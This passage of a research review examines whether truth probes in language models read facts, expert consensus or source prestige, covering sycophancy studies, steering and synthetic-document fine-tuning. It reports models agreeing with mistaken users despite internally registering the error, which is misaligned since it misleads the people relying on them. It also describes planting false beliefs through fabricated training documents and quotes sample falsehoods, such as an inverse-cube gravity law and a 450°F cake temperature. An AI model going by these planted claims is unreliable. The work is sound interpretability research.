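| What the probe tracks | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|
| The facts | Near 1 |
| Expert consensus learned in training | Near 1 |
| The model's belief, if it is lying | Near 1 |
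| The model's belief, if the user has persuaded it | Near 0.5 |
| The standing of the person endorsing the answer | Near 0.5 |

The results were about the same as before, so the probes do not seem to follow either the facts or the consensus in textbooks in this setting. The format may also have lowered their scores, since the model answers with an option letter instead of a full statement, but the score of 0.74 in base models suggests that format is only part of the problem.

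The success of probes trained on the changed answers doesn't show that the model was lying. When the model changes its answer, the professor's answer conflicts with the one the model would have given on its own, whereas in the control the two match. A fully persuaded model could still represent that conflict, or be less confident because of it. Ying and colleagues found that the model changed its answer less often when it had been more confident at first, as one would expect if it were weighing the professor's view against its own.

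Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, provide more evidence for persuasion. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, on exam questions in which someone backed a wrong option. The models followed credible outside sources more often than they followed the user, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

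A model that agrees only to please the user should behave differently when the user cannot see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and found little difference in their behavior. They had checked separately that the models understood these instructions and used them where they mattered.

Shapira and colleagues also studied two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of agreement with mistaken users, they identified 1,000 weights in each model and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct answers from reliable sources. They conclude that sycophancy is largely a failure of a useful process in which models update their answers on new information. Even if both behaviors share a process, that doesn't prove that the models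 believe the new answer, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot directly establish what a model thinks beyond what it says.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the opposite view based on tests of 12 open models. For each attention head, he measured how much its output differed between true and false statements, and between users with correct and mistaken opinions. Between 40 and 87 percent of the most responsive heads were the same in both comparisons. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with mistaken users from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy on isolated statements rose only from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey concludes that models detect the user's error and agree anyway.

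His experiments show that these heads help a model resist false claims, but the comparison is between correct and mistaken users, not between cases where the model gave in and cases where it resisted. Gemma resisted most mistaken opinions, so the error signal could come mainly from those cases. A model could also detect a conflict and still be persuaded. A householder in 1855 could have noticed that the Board of Health's verdict conflicted with what he had seen in his own street, and still have trusted the Board.

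Pandey's probes transferred between sycophancy and false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models. Ying and colleagues measured something different, which may explain why their results seem to contradict Pandey's. Pandey applied probes at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, to detect whether the user is wrong, while Ying and colleagues applied theirs to the model's answer to test whether it had changed. A model could represent the user's claim as false at first, then stop doing so once it has adopted the claim as its answer.

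The speaker's expertise may matter as well. Neither Pandey's users nor Tran's had any stated expertise. Tran's users simply insisted on a wrong answer, and the model usually rated the answer it had just adopted as probably false, which looks more like compliance than persuasion. Ying and colleagues' users had doctorates and claimed to have considered the question carefully, which gives a model more reason to change its view. Persuasion is therefore a serious explanation for the score of 0.55, and the ordinary probe may have been right about many of the answers labelled as lies. To test this, researchers could keep the professor's opinion in the prompt and have the model use the answer in a later task where agreeing with the professor brings no benefit.

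### Has anyone compared prestige with truth in the same model?

Together, these studies show that models respond to a source's standing and that their activations contain information about it. They provide much less evidence about whether ordinary truth probes pick up this information. Joswin and colleagues come closest to testing this. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, they compared the change in activations caused by a hint from each medical rank with a "knowledge direction". The cosine similarity stayed between −0.15 and 0.15 at the layer where the physician's hint took over. They conclude that the models represent authority and factual knowledge largely independently.

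However, the knowledge direction separates questions the model answered correctly from those it answered wrongly, not true statements from false ones, so it may measure how easy a question is. Ordinary cosine similarity is also a poor guide to whether two probes detect the same thing. Ying and colleagues found values near zero for most pairs of truth probes, even though some of those probes transferred almost perfectly. A cosine similarity below 0.15 is therefore compatible with substantial overlap.

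Joswin and colleagues also argue that a physician's hint erases the correct answer from the activations. They trained a probe to identify the correct option letter in prompts without hints. On questions where the hint changed Gemma's answer, the probe's accuracy fell from above 90 percent to about 5 percent in the late layers, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. But without hints, the correct letter was usually also the one Gemma was about to give, so the probe may have learned to detect the answer Gemma was about to give. Testing for erasure would require a new probe trained on prompts with hints. In one of their examples, Gemma reasoned correctly about a diabetic patient despite the physician's hint, then chose an option that contradicted its reasoning, so at least some of the relevant knowledge had survived.

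Other studies examine agreement with users instead of source prestige. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) found limited overlap between truth-related directions and a direction for abandoning a correct answer when a user expresses doubt. Pandey found more overlap, with cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81 between sycophancy and false statements. Ying and colleagues compared truth probes with answers endorsed by experts, but every user in their study had impressive credentials, so they could not separate the effect of the credentials from that of the opinion. Kumar and Chopra found directions for authority but did not compare them with a truth direction.

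None of these studies has measured how much a model's representation of source prestige overlaps with its ordinary truth direction. A suitable test would pair the same true and false statements with high-ranking and low-ranking endorsers, then check whether rank alone changes the score of a probe trained on plain factual statements.

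## Steering experiments

A model may not use everything that a probe can read from its activations, so researchers also test whether changing the activations changes its answers. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* estimated an authority direction from facts about states and applied it to facts about countries, then did the reverse. In both cases the direction separated high-authority from low-authority prompts almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.995). But swapping the activations' values along this direction between matched prompts had almost no effect on the model's answers (at most 0.038), although changing the wording had a large effect. The model may use authority through other directions, or across several layers at once, which the experiment didn't test because it changed only one layer at a time.

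### The operation and its controls

Steering adds α times a direction *v* to an activation *h*, and a negative α pushes *h* the opposite way. Researchers can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along it. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), adding *v* with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and removing *v* gives (0, 4).

Any large push may change a model's answers, so the first control is a push of the same size in a random direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered Qwen2-7B along a direction learned from correct and incorrect answers. Going from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one changed the model's score by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction at right angles to the learned one.

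A direction can also pass this test even if changing it damages the model's general abilities, so researchers check unrelated tasks. After removing their authority direction, Kumar and Chopra detected no change in accuracy on general exam questions or school mathematics. But each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so they could not rule out losses of 6 to 14 points, depending on the model.

A third problem is that a large α can produce activations that never occur naturally. Swapping values between two prompts partly avoids this. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* presented the same false claim about an object's colour with high or low authority ("definitely purple" or "an unverified rumor"), then swapped only the values along the authority direction between the two versions, at eight layers. This closed 68 percent of the gap in behaviour between the versions in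 Qwen, 56 percent in Llama and 30 percent in OLMo. Random directions closed almost none of it, so the models do seem to use the authority information on this task.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark ran the best-known early steering experiment on truth. They gave LLaMA-13B a prompt with several statements about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by one without a label. To find out where to intervene, they swapped single activations between two prompts, one ending in a true statement and the other in a false one. One group of activations that affected the answer was at the token that ends the statement, in layers 7 to 13. They then added a truth direction to these activations when the last statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true.

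They measured success by how far the push moved the model from its usual response to false statements towards its usual response to true ones:

effect = (*D*\* − *D*₍false₎) / (*D*₍true₎ − *D*₍false₎)

Here *D* is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements, and *D*\* is its value for false statements after the push. If *D* is normally 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the push raises it to 0.54 for false ones, the effect is 1.14/1.2 = 0.95. An effect of 1 means the pushed model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally does true ones. The measure for the opposite push works the same way.

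| Data used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| City locations | Mass-mean | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| City locations and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The strongest push took the model from an average of 77 percent TRUE on true statements to 92 percent FALSE. The direction came from sentences about cities and the test used Spanish words, so the model must use something common to both subjects.

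The last row makes it harder to say what these directions represent. Marks and Tegmark conclude that directions from likely and unlikely text have a much smaller effect. This holds for logistic regression, but the mass-mean direction had an effect of 0.61 in turning false to true, close to the 0.72 for the direction from city locations. A direction found without truth labels can therefore produce much of the same effect. The experiment also can't separate truth from consensus, because pushing the model towards "educated people accept this" would also make it label the same Spanish translations TRUE.

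### Inference-time intervention and popular misconceptions

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered models as they generated free-form answers to questions. They used labelled answers to find attention heads whose outputs carried information about truth, then shifted those outputs along the learned directions during generation. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, this raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. Li and colleagues also found a trade-off with helpfulness, and the benchmark counts answers such as "I have no comment" as truthful. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the mass-mean direction clearly outperformed directions from logistic regression and contrast-consistent search here as well.

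For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. They expected larger models to be less truthful if models learn falsehoods from the text they imitate.

The benchmark therefore separates truth from popular belief but not from expert opinion, because its correct answers rest on reference sources such as Wikipedia. One question is what happens to people who often crack their knuckles. Pushing a model towards popular belief would make it more likely to answer "arthritis", while pushing it towards either medical opinion or the truth would make it less likely to. A similar benchmark compiled from the reference works of 1855 would have listed "foul air" as the cause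 of cholera, so pushing a model towards the expert opinion of the time would have raised its score while making its answer less accurate.

### What an authority vector contains

Mammen and colleagues steered along a direction meant to represent expertise. They took about 30 questions in each subject and wrote correct answers in the styles of people with different levels of expertise, without saying who was speaking. In one pair, the expert version calls CRISPR a "genome-editing technology derived from the bacterial immune system", and the other calls it a way to "basically 'edit' your genes". For science questions, the authority vector was

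*v* = average activation for professor-style answers − average activation for high-schooler-style answers

Subtracting the vector made models less likely to follow a physician who endorsed a wrong answer, and their accuracy on medical questions rose back towards what it was without any hint. Adding it made endorsements from low-ranking people more persuasive. The vector came from writing style alone but changed how models responded to a job title, so writing style and job titles seem to share some representation.

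It is less clear that this representation encodes authority. The professor-style answers are also more formal, technical and confident, and subtracting their average removes all of these features at once. Mammen and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random vector, or whether subtraction also stops a model from benefiting when the physician is right. A better test would use formal and casual answers, each in confident and hesitant versions. Researchers could then derive separate vectors for formality and confidence and compare how much each affects deference.

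Confidence alone looks like the weakest candidate. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, a direction estimated from "I am certain" and "I might be wrong" had little steering effect in Qwen, while directions from credible sources and cited evidence had large effects. Kumar and Chopra built their authority direction from endorsements instead of writing styles, and they ruled out emotional tone as an explanation for it. The authority direction barely overlapped with directions for how pleasant or exciting words are, and removing those directions did not reduce agreement with wrong sources. Neither study tested formality.

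Removing Kumar and Chopra's direction cut agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 42.7 to 5.2 percent in Qwen3.5, and by 16 to 30 points in three other models, but hardly changed it in Gemma-4. When they added the direction to prompts without any endorsement, the same four models changed 16 to 59 percent of their correct answers to wrong ones at the most effective settings. A direction fitted to shuffled labels had no such effect. The direction probably does more than increase trust in sources, since these prompts had no source to trust.

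Joswin and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the writing-style vector, found no general authority vector. For each question, they subtracted the model's activations without a hint from its activations with a physician's wrong hint. Adding this difference back for the same question changed 63 to 82 percent of the answers that the physician's hint had changed, but the average difference over all questions did no better than a random vector. They conclude that the authority signal is tied to the content of each question. A simpler explanation is that each difference contains the letter the physician endorsed, so a push towards B on one question and a push towards D on another largely cancel in the average. Joswin and colleagues also intervened at the layer where the endorsed letter takes over, while Mammen and colleagues had the most success in the middle layers, where a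 vector might still change how much weight the model gives the hint.

### Which truth direction should work best?

Ying and colleagues compared a direction that separates true from false across many kinds of data with directions specific to one kind. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with most of the specific directions raised this difference, by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93, so neither would often change the model's answer.

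Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific directions, useful to a probe but not used by the model. They also point out that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and a test of plain facts does not measure sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The general direction had to fit answers that an expert user had influenced, and the features that let it detect those answers may have made it worse at steering factual ones.

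The best probe can be a poor steering direction, even on a single kind of data. In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, the direction that best separated true from false answers had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the plain difference between the two groups' averages.

The earlier example of long and short sentences shows how this can happen. The long false sentence has the activation (1, 2), and the long true one has (3, 2). Adding the difference of averages, (2, 0), turns the first activation exactly into the second. Adding the logistic regression direction, (1, −1), instead gives (2, 1). The probe gives this point the same score as a true sentence, but the activation has also moved a quarter of the way towards that of a short sentence. This shift comes from the probe's correction for length, which improves its readings but has a side effect when the direction is used to steer.

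The difference of averages does not always steer better. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows. The difference of averages (the mass-mean direction) separated the cases best, but it scored only 0.156 on the paper's measure of steering success and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four separate probes scored 0.530. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness data also came from TruthfulQA, so their result concerns whatever separates correct answers from misconceptions, which could be expert consensus.

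A direction's effect can even reverse within one conversation. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction to Gemma's activations just before it answered yes-or-no questions, to predict whether "yes" was correct. In an empty prompt, pushing along this direction made "yes" more likely. After the conversation about chakras, the same push made "no" more likely on questions about that topic. After the conversation about consciousness, it again made "yes" more likely. A direction that works in one long conversation therefore may not work in another. Their probing results used a different direction, measured after the answer, so the reversal does not show how the model uses that one.

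### Crossing truth and authority

None of these studies steered the same model along both a truth direction and an authority direction and measured how each affected the other's readout. Kumar and Chopra compared sources with users by removing each direction and measuring agreement with both kinds of endorser, and their design could be adapted to truth and authority. They also replaced part of the signal for a source with the signal for a user, without changing the text, which removed 55 to 61 percent of the difference in agreement.

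To adapt this design, researchers could estimate a truth direction from plain facts and an authority direction from claims endorsed by people of high and low rank. Each rank should endorse true and false claims equally often, so that authority doesn't predict truth. The two readouts would be a truth probe's score for the claim and another probe's estimate of the endorser's rank. Researchers should also record the model's answers to "Is this claim true?" and "How reliable is this person?", in case a probe misses information the model uses.

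The push and the readout must be at different layers. If both are at the same layer, adding α*v* changes a probe's score *w* · *h* by exactly α(*w* · *v*), which depends only on the angle and lengths of the two vectors and reveals nothing about the model. With a push at layer 12 and a readout at layer 20, say, the change also depends on what the model computes in between. Assuming that both pushes work on their own readouts and random ones do not, there are four possible results:

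| Authority push changes the truth readout | Truth push changes the authority readout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model keeps the two largely separate |
| Yes | No | The endorser's rank affects how the model assesses the claim |
| No | Yes | The model judges endorsers by whether their claims are true |
| Yes | Yes | The two affect each other, or both directions contain a general signal of support |

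If steering along the authority direction changes the truth probe's output, the model could be deferring to the endorser, or the probe could be responding directly to prestige. Testing claims without an endorser would help to distinguish these two explanations. More trust in sources should not affect the score of "Paris is in Japan" when nobody has endorsed it. If the score rises, the authority direction probably includes a general push towards "true" or "yes". Questions whose correct answer is "no" would show whether steering only favours the word "yes".

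This experiment would test only source prestige. Removing the authority direction might make a model disregard a physician's claim in the prompt but still represent as true everything it learned from physicians in training. A second version could steer along a consensus direction, such as the one Sturgeon and colleagues found for what people of a past era believed. It would measure whether steering changes the truth readout for "Cholera spreads through foul air" when the prompt names neither a date nor a source.

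## Training experiments that control what the sources say

A prompt can add another endorsement, but it can't change the documents from which a model learned what experts think. Some researchers have therefore written their own training documents, deciding what each source says and whether it is right, and then checked what the trained model treats as true.

### Two tags with different track records

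Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns more from a source that has been right before. They gave 4,000 famous people random aliases and wrote short definitions stating who each alias stands for. Every definition contained one of two tags, representing two sources. The tags were random strings, so the model could learn which one to trust only from the training data.

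The researchers fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages:

| Stage and source | Definition | Separate question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, reliable tag | TAG-A xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| Stage 1, unreliable tag | TAG-B abc Socrates | Where did abc live? UK |
| Stage 2, reliable tag | TAG-A bgn Darwin | None |
| Stage 2, unreliable tag | TAG-B qwe Curie | None |

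In stage 1, the answers about an alias always fitted the person named in its definition if the definition had the reliable tag, and never did if it had the unreliable tag. This stage included 1,000 people per tag. Stage 2 added definitions for 320 new people per tag, with no questions to show whether those definitions were right. The researchers then asked the model about the new people and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition.

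The model answered more accurately about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions, and it was larger for direct questions about the name behind an alias. Nothing in stage 2 rewarded this behaviour. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so it had learned what both sources said but made more use of the reliable one. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

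One variation resembles the dispute between Snow and the Board of Health. In stage 1, the researchers made the reliable tag wrong for 5 percent of the people and the unreliable tag right for 5 percent. The model then adopted the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's right ones, even though five training answers about each person contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the right ones. In this small setting, a source's good record outweighed direct evidence about the person. When each tag was right half the time, the tag made no difference.

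It is less clear whether the model had learned to trust the reliable tag or only to distrust the other one. When stage 2 introduced some aliases with a third tag that the model had never seen, the model named the people behind them even more accurately than the people behind aliases introduced with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the result reversed when they merged the two stages into one.

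"Reliable" here means that a source agrees with the rest of the training data. In a collection of medical writing from 1850, the Board of Health's tag would have counted as reliable and Snow's as unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly worry that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could look well supported because so many texts repeat them.

The model's activations did not always show which source it had learned from. After stage 1, the researchers trained a linear probe on questions about an alias to predict which tag had defined it. The probe did no better than guessing, though it succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definitions. A source's standing can therefore affect how firmly a model learns a claim even when a probe can't identify the source, so a search for source prestige in the activations could miss this effect.

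The way training changes the model's weights may explain this. Each example pushes the weights in some direction. After stage 1, a new definition with the reliable tag pushed them in a direction closer to that of correct answers about the same person, so learning the definition would also improve the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this alignment but could not establish its cause.

The 2023 study *Taken out of context* trained models on contradictory descriptions of the same chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. Further training examples matched TechNews in 50 to 100 percent of cases. Models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer.

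### Source labels in ordinary pretraining

Real training text is seldom labelled for reliability, but developers can add each document's web address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that this speeds up learning. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source, and that the benefit does not depend on prestigious names. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched the test performance of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels that scored each document's educational quality made no noticeable difference.

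These results fit Andreas's argument that a model predicts text better when it can infer who wrote it. They are weaker evidence about trust, since educational quality is not the same as accuracy, and faster learning doesn't show that a model treats one website as more reliable than another.

Training with labels can also make later tests harder to interpret. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on texts from artificial grammars. Models trained with labels were worse than those trained without them at inferring a text's hidden properties from short prompts, but did as well on longer ones. Most truth probes use short statements without labels, so a weak truth signal in a model trained with labels might only mean that the model could not tell what kind of text it was processing. Ending pretraining with a phase without labels is meant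 to prevent this dependence on them.

### Manufacturing a consensus

A tag changes how much weight a source gets, but the claims stay simple. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and papers that all treat one false claim as established. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, with a persuasive system prompt and with a technique that edits the model's weights directly.

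They tested 24 false claims of four kinds. The table's third column covers a task in which a model reads a passage stating the claim and has to find what is false in it. The last column covers a probe that looks for any consistent difference between the implanted claims and true ones.

| Kind of claim | Example | Does the model find the error? | Does the probe detect the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
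| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually not | No, for every claim |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually not | Yes, for two of five claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually not | Yes |
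| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often | Yes |

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth, which they divide into three parts. The first is whether the model uses a claim in tasks that never mention it. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long hot ovens last. Fine-tuned models and models given the persuasive prompt mostly applied the false claim in such tasks. Models whose weights had been edited directly usually did not.

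The second part is resistance to challenge. The researchers either told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Fine-tuned models mostly kept the claim, while prompted ones often gave it up. Longer reasoning also had little effect. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

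The third part is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. Both fine-tuning and prompting succeeded for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones.

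The probe classified the claim as true in the prompted models, but these models gave it up under pressure, which suggests that they had never really adopted it. This casts doubt on the probe as a measure of belief. The probe may have been tracking what the prompt asserted, as Lampinen and colleagues' probes seemed to track the role a model was playing. But a believer can also change their mind when challenged, so giving up the claim does not prove that the models had not believed it before.

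### What the stricter probe detects

For a second, better-controlled probe, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 others they had not implanted. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The implanted true claims were a control, because without them the probe could succeed by recognising anything that came from synthetic documents.

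This probe found most of the false claims, so the model's activations distinguished them from genuine knowledge even when its answers did not. That need not mean the model represented them as doubtful. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe down into features, some of which responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text was. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. A claim that the documents presented as a startling discovery could produce different activations for that reason alone.

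Fine-tuning a model on one subject also changes its activations on unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues found information about the implanted claim in the average change in activations on ordinary web pages, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the same problem. Mixing web pages into the fine-tuning data reduces these traces. To interpret a change in a truth probe's reading, researchers should therefore also fine-tune a model on true claims and measure how much the reading changes.

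### Why claims against basic knowledge stay fragile

The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so the false law had evidently not replaced the correct one everywhere. Success depended heavily on how plausible a claim was before training. On most of the tests, the probability that the original model assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question explained nearly 60 percent of the variation in success.

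Implanting a claim typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents continued to help with egregious claims. For one egregious claim, about an "ignore below" comment, belief on open-ended questions was 80 percent with 40,000 different documents and 50 percent when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead.

One explanation is that a false claim is harder to instill when it conflicts with other things the model has learned. An inverse cube law conflicts with what it has learned about orbits, tides and spacecraft, while very little depends on a golfer's decision in 2022. But a signal that only counted how often each claim appears in texts would also be harder to shift for gravity. Suppose 100 pretraining documents report the golfer's actual decision and 2 million state the inverse square law. If 40,000 false documents are added on each topic, they make up 99.8 percent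 of the documents about the golfer but only 2 percent of those about gravity.

Slocum and colleagues' egregious claims mostly contradict facts that are both often repeated and well connected to other facts, so they don't clearly separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by trying to overwrite some facts that texts often repeat but few other facts depend on, such as the year a famous novel appeared, and some that texts seldom state but many other facts depend on. The second group should be harder to overwrite if inconsistency with other knowledge protects a fact, and the first group should be harder if repetition does.

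### Famous names and warnings in the documents

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents in several ways to test whether apparent authority mattered. One version credited the claim to well-known people and institutions, another to invented ones, and a third to nobody. All three worked equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Stating the claim clearly and not contradicting it mattered most.

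A source's style may influence models more than its name. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) found that false information written like a research paper reduced models' accuracy more than the same kind of information written like a tweet.

The result on names doesn't necessarily contradict Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models learn more from a reliable source. In that study, the two sources had opposite track records, and the effect was small. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed, so the model never saw a famous institution contradict an unknown one. With 40,000 documents supporting the same claim, a famous name may also have made little difference. The experiment shows that a claim can be implanted without a prestigious source, but it didn't test whether prestige affects which of two conflicting claims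 a model adopts when equal numbers of documents support each.

The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they listed which parts were false as well. Both notices weakened belief in the egregious claims but, surprisingly, had little or no effect on the others. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, so they either did not use this ability during training or absorbed the claims anyway.

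Only an instruction to pretend made a large difference. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with a message stating that a claim was false but that the model must act as if it were true. When they removed the message, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that the training had changed a role the model can play rather than its usual way of answering. The same distinction matters when a model plays a historical character, because the model may not share the character's mistaken views.

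Unlike a careful reader, the fine-tuned models seem to have given substantial weight to documents labeled as false and to have treated 40,000 documents from one generator as if they were independent sources. This looks more like accumulating assertions than deferring to trustworthy sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) similarly found that repeating information in a prompt can reverse a model's preference between sources, though fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility taught models to ignore the repetition.

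### A tag that makes any claim look true

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) combined a source tag with synthetic documents in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many different claims, most of them false. Before each document, they placed its claim in a special "facts" tag, and the document always agreed with the tag. They then put new false claims in the tag and asked the model ordinary questions.

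A response counted as belief only if it followed the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The trained model was still easier to argue out of a claim than a model fine-tuned on that claim.

To look inside the model, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while the model answered:

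| Model | Claim | Words about falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False, in the tag | Frequent |
| Fine-tuned on one false claim | That claim | Rare |
| Fine-tuned on one false claim | A different false claim | Frequent |
| Fine-tuned to follow the tag | A new false claim, in the tag | Rare |

The second and third rows show that learning one false claim did not make the model credulous in general. In the last row, the model had read no documents about the new claim, so the tag's record during training was enough to remove the internal signs of falsity. At least this readout, then, can follow a source instead of the model's earlier knowledge of the subject. But finding few words about falsity doesn't show that the model represents the claim as true. It could have learned to write as if the tag were right without raising doubts, and the researchers acknowledge that behaviour cannot rule this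 out for claims about the model's own situation.

### Belief and consensus move together

When training on synthetic documents changes a probe's reading from "false" to "true", the reading has followed the amount of testimony for the claim. The facts about cake baking did not change, so the probe cannot have been detecting them independently of the training text. It could still have been measuring the model's belief. A person who read thousands of consistent reports and had no reason to distrust them would come to believe the claim, and a perfect probe of that belief would change its reading too.

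The documents contained invented evidence as well as an invented consensus. One false claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The documents supported it with made-up brain scans and a made-up analysis of 14 million trades. A model that ignored authority and considered only evidence would therefore have had grounds to accept the claim.

The fine-tuned models also used the false baking temperature in their code, so they did more than record what the documents said. But this behaviour does not show what the probe was reading. The documents had changed the model's belief and any separate record of what most texts say in the same direction, so the probe could have been reading that record instead of the belief.

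The model trained to pretend offers a way to separate repeated assertion of a claim from acceptance of it, because it had processed many statements of a false claim but did not accept the claim in its ordinary answers. If an ordinary truth probe classified the claim as true, the probe would probably be responding to repeated assertion. If the probe classified it as false, that would be evidence against a simple count of assertions, but the probe could still be tracking a consensus signal that ignores statements made in pretence. Ruling that out would require training documents that present experts as sincerely endorsing a claim while also reporting evidence against it, perhaps with a model trained from scratch so that it has no earlier knowledge of the answer.

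## Naturally occurring disagreements between authority and fact

Researchers who write their own training documents choose what the authorities in those documents get wrong. Ordinary training text already contains many real mistakes by authorities. Scientists of the past believed theories that later evidence overturned, governments promote accounts that outside sources contradict, and much of the public accepts claims that psychologists reject. Each kind of disagreement separates truth from a different kind of endorsement:

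| Disagreement | Example of a false claim | Who endorses it | What it separates from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past science | The luminiferous aether transmits light | Most physicists of the 1880s | The expert consensus of an earlier period |
| Official positions | Government policy has always protected Uyghur traditions | The Chinese government | Endorsement by a government, and often the model's own answer |
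| Popular myths | People use only 10 percent of their brains | Much of the public | Popular belief |

### Past science

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon and colleagues compare false claims that a historical character would have believed with false claims the character would have rejected. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Herodotus, and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 short statements of each kind. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin in 1882:

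| | Darwin would endorse it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

Both claims in the top row are false, so a probe that separates claims like these must be using endorsement or something correlated with it. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B separated such claims with 95.2 percent accuracy. The researchers also trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.003.

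That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about 1/√8192 ≈ 0.01. There can also be substantial overlap despite a cosine near zero, as Ying and colleagues' truth probes showed.

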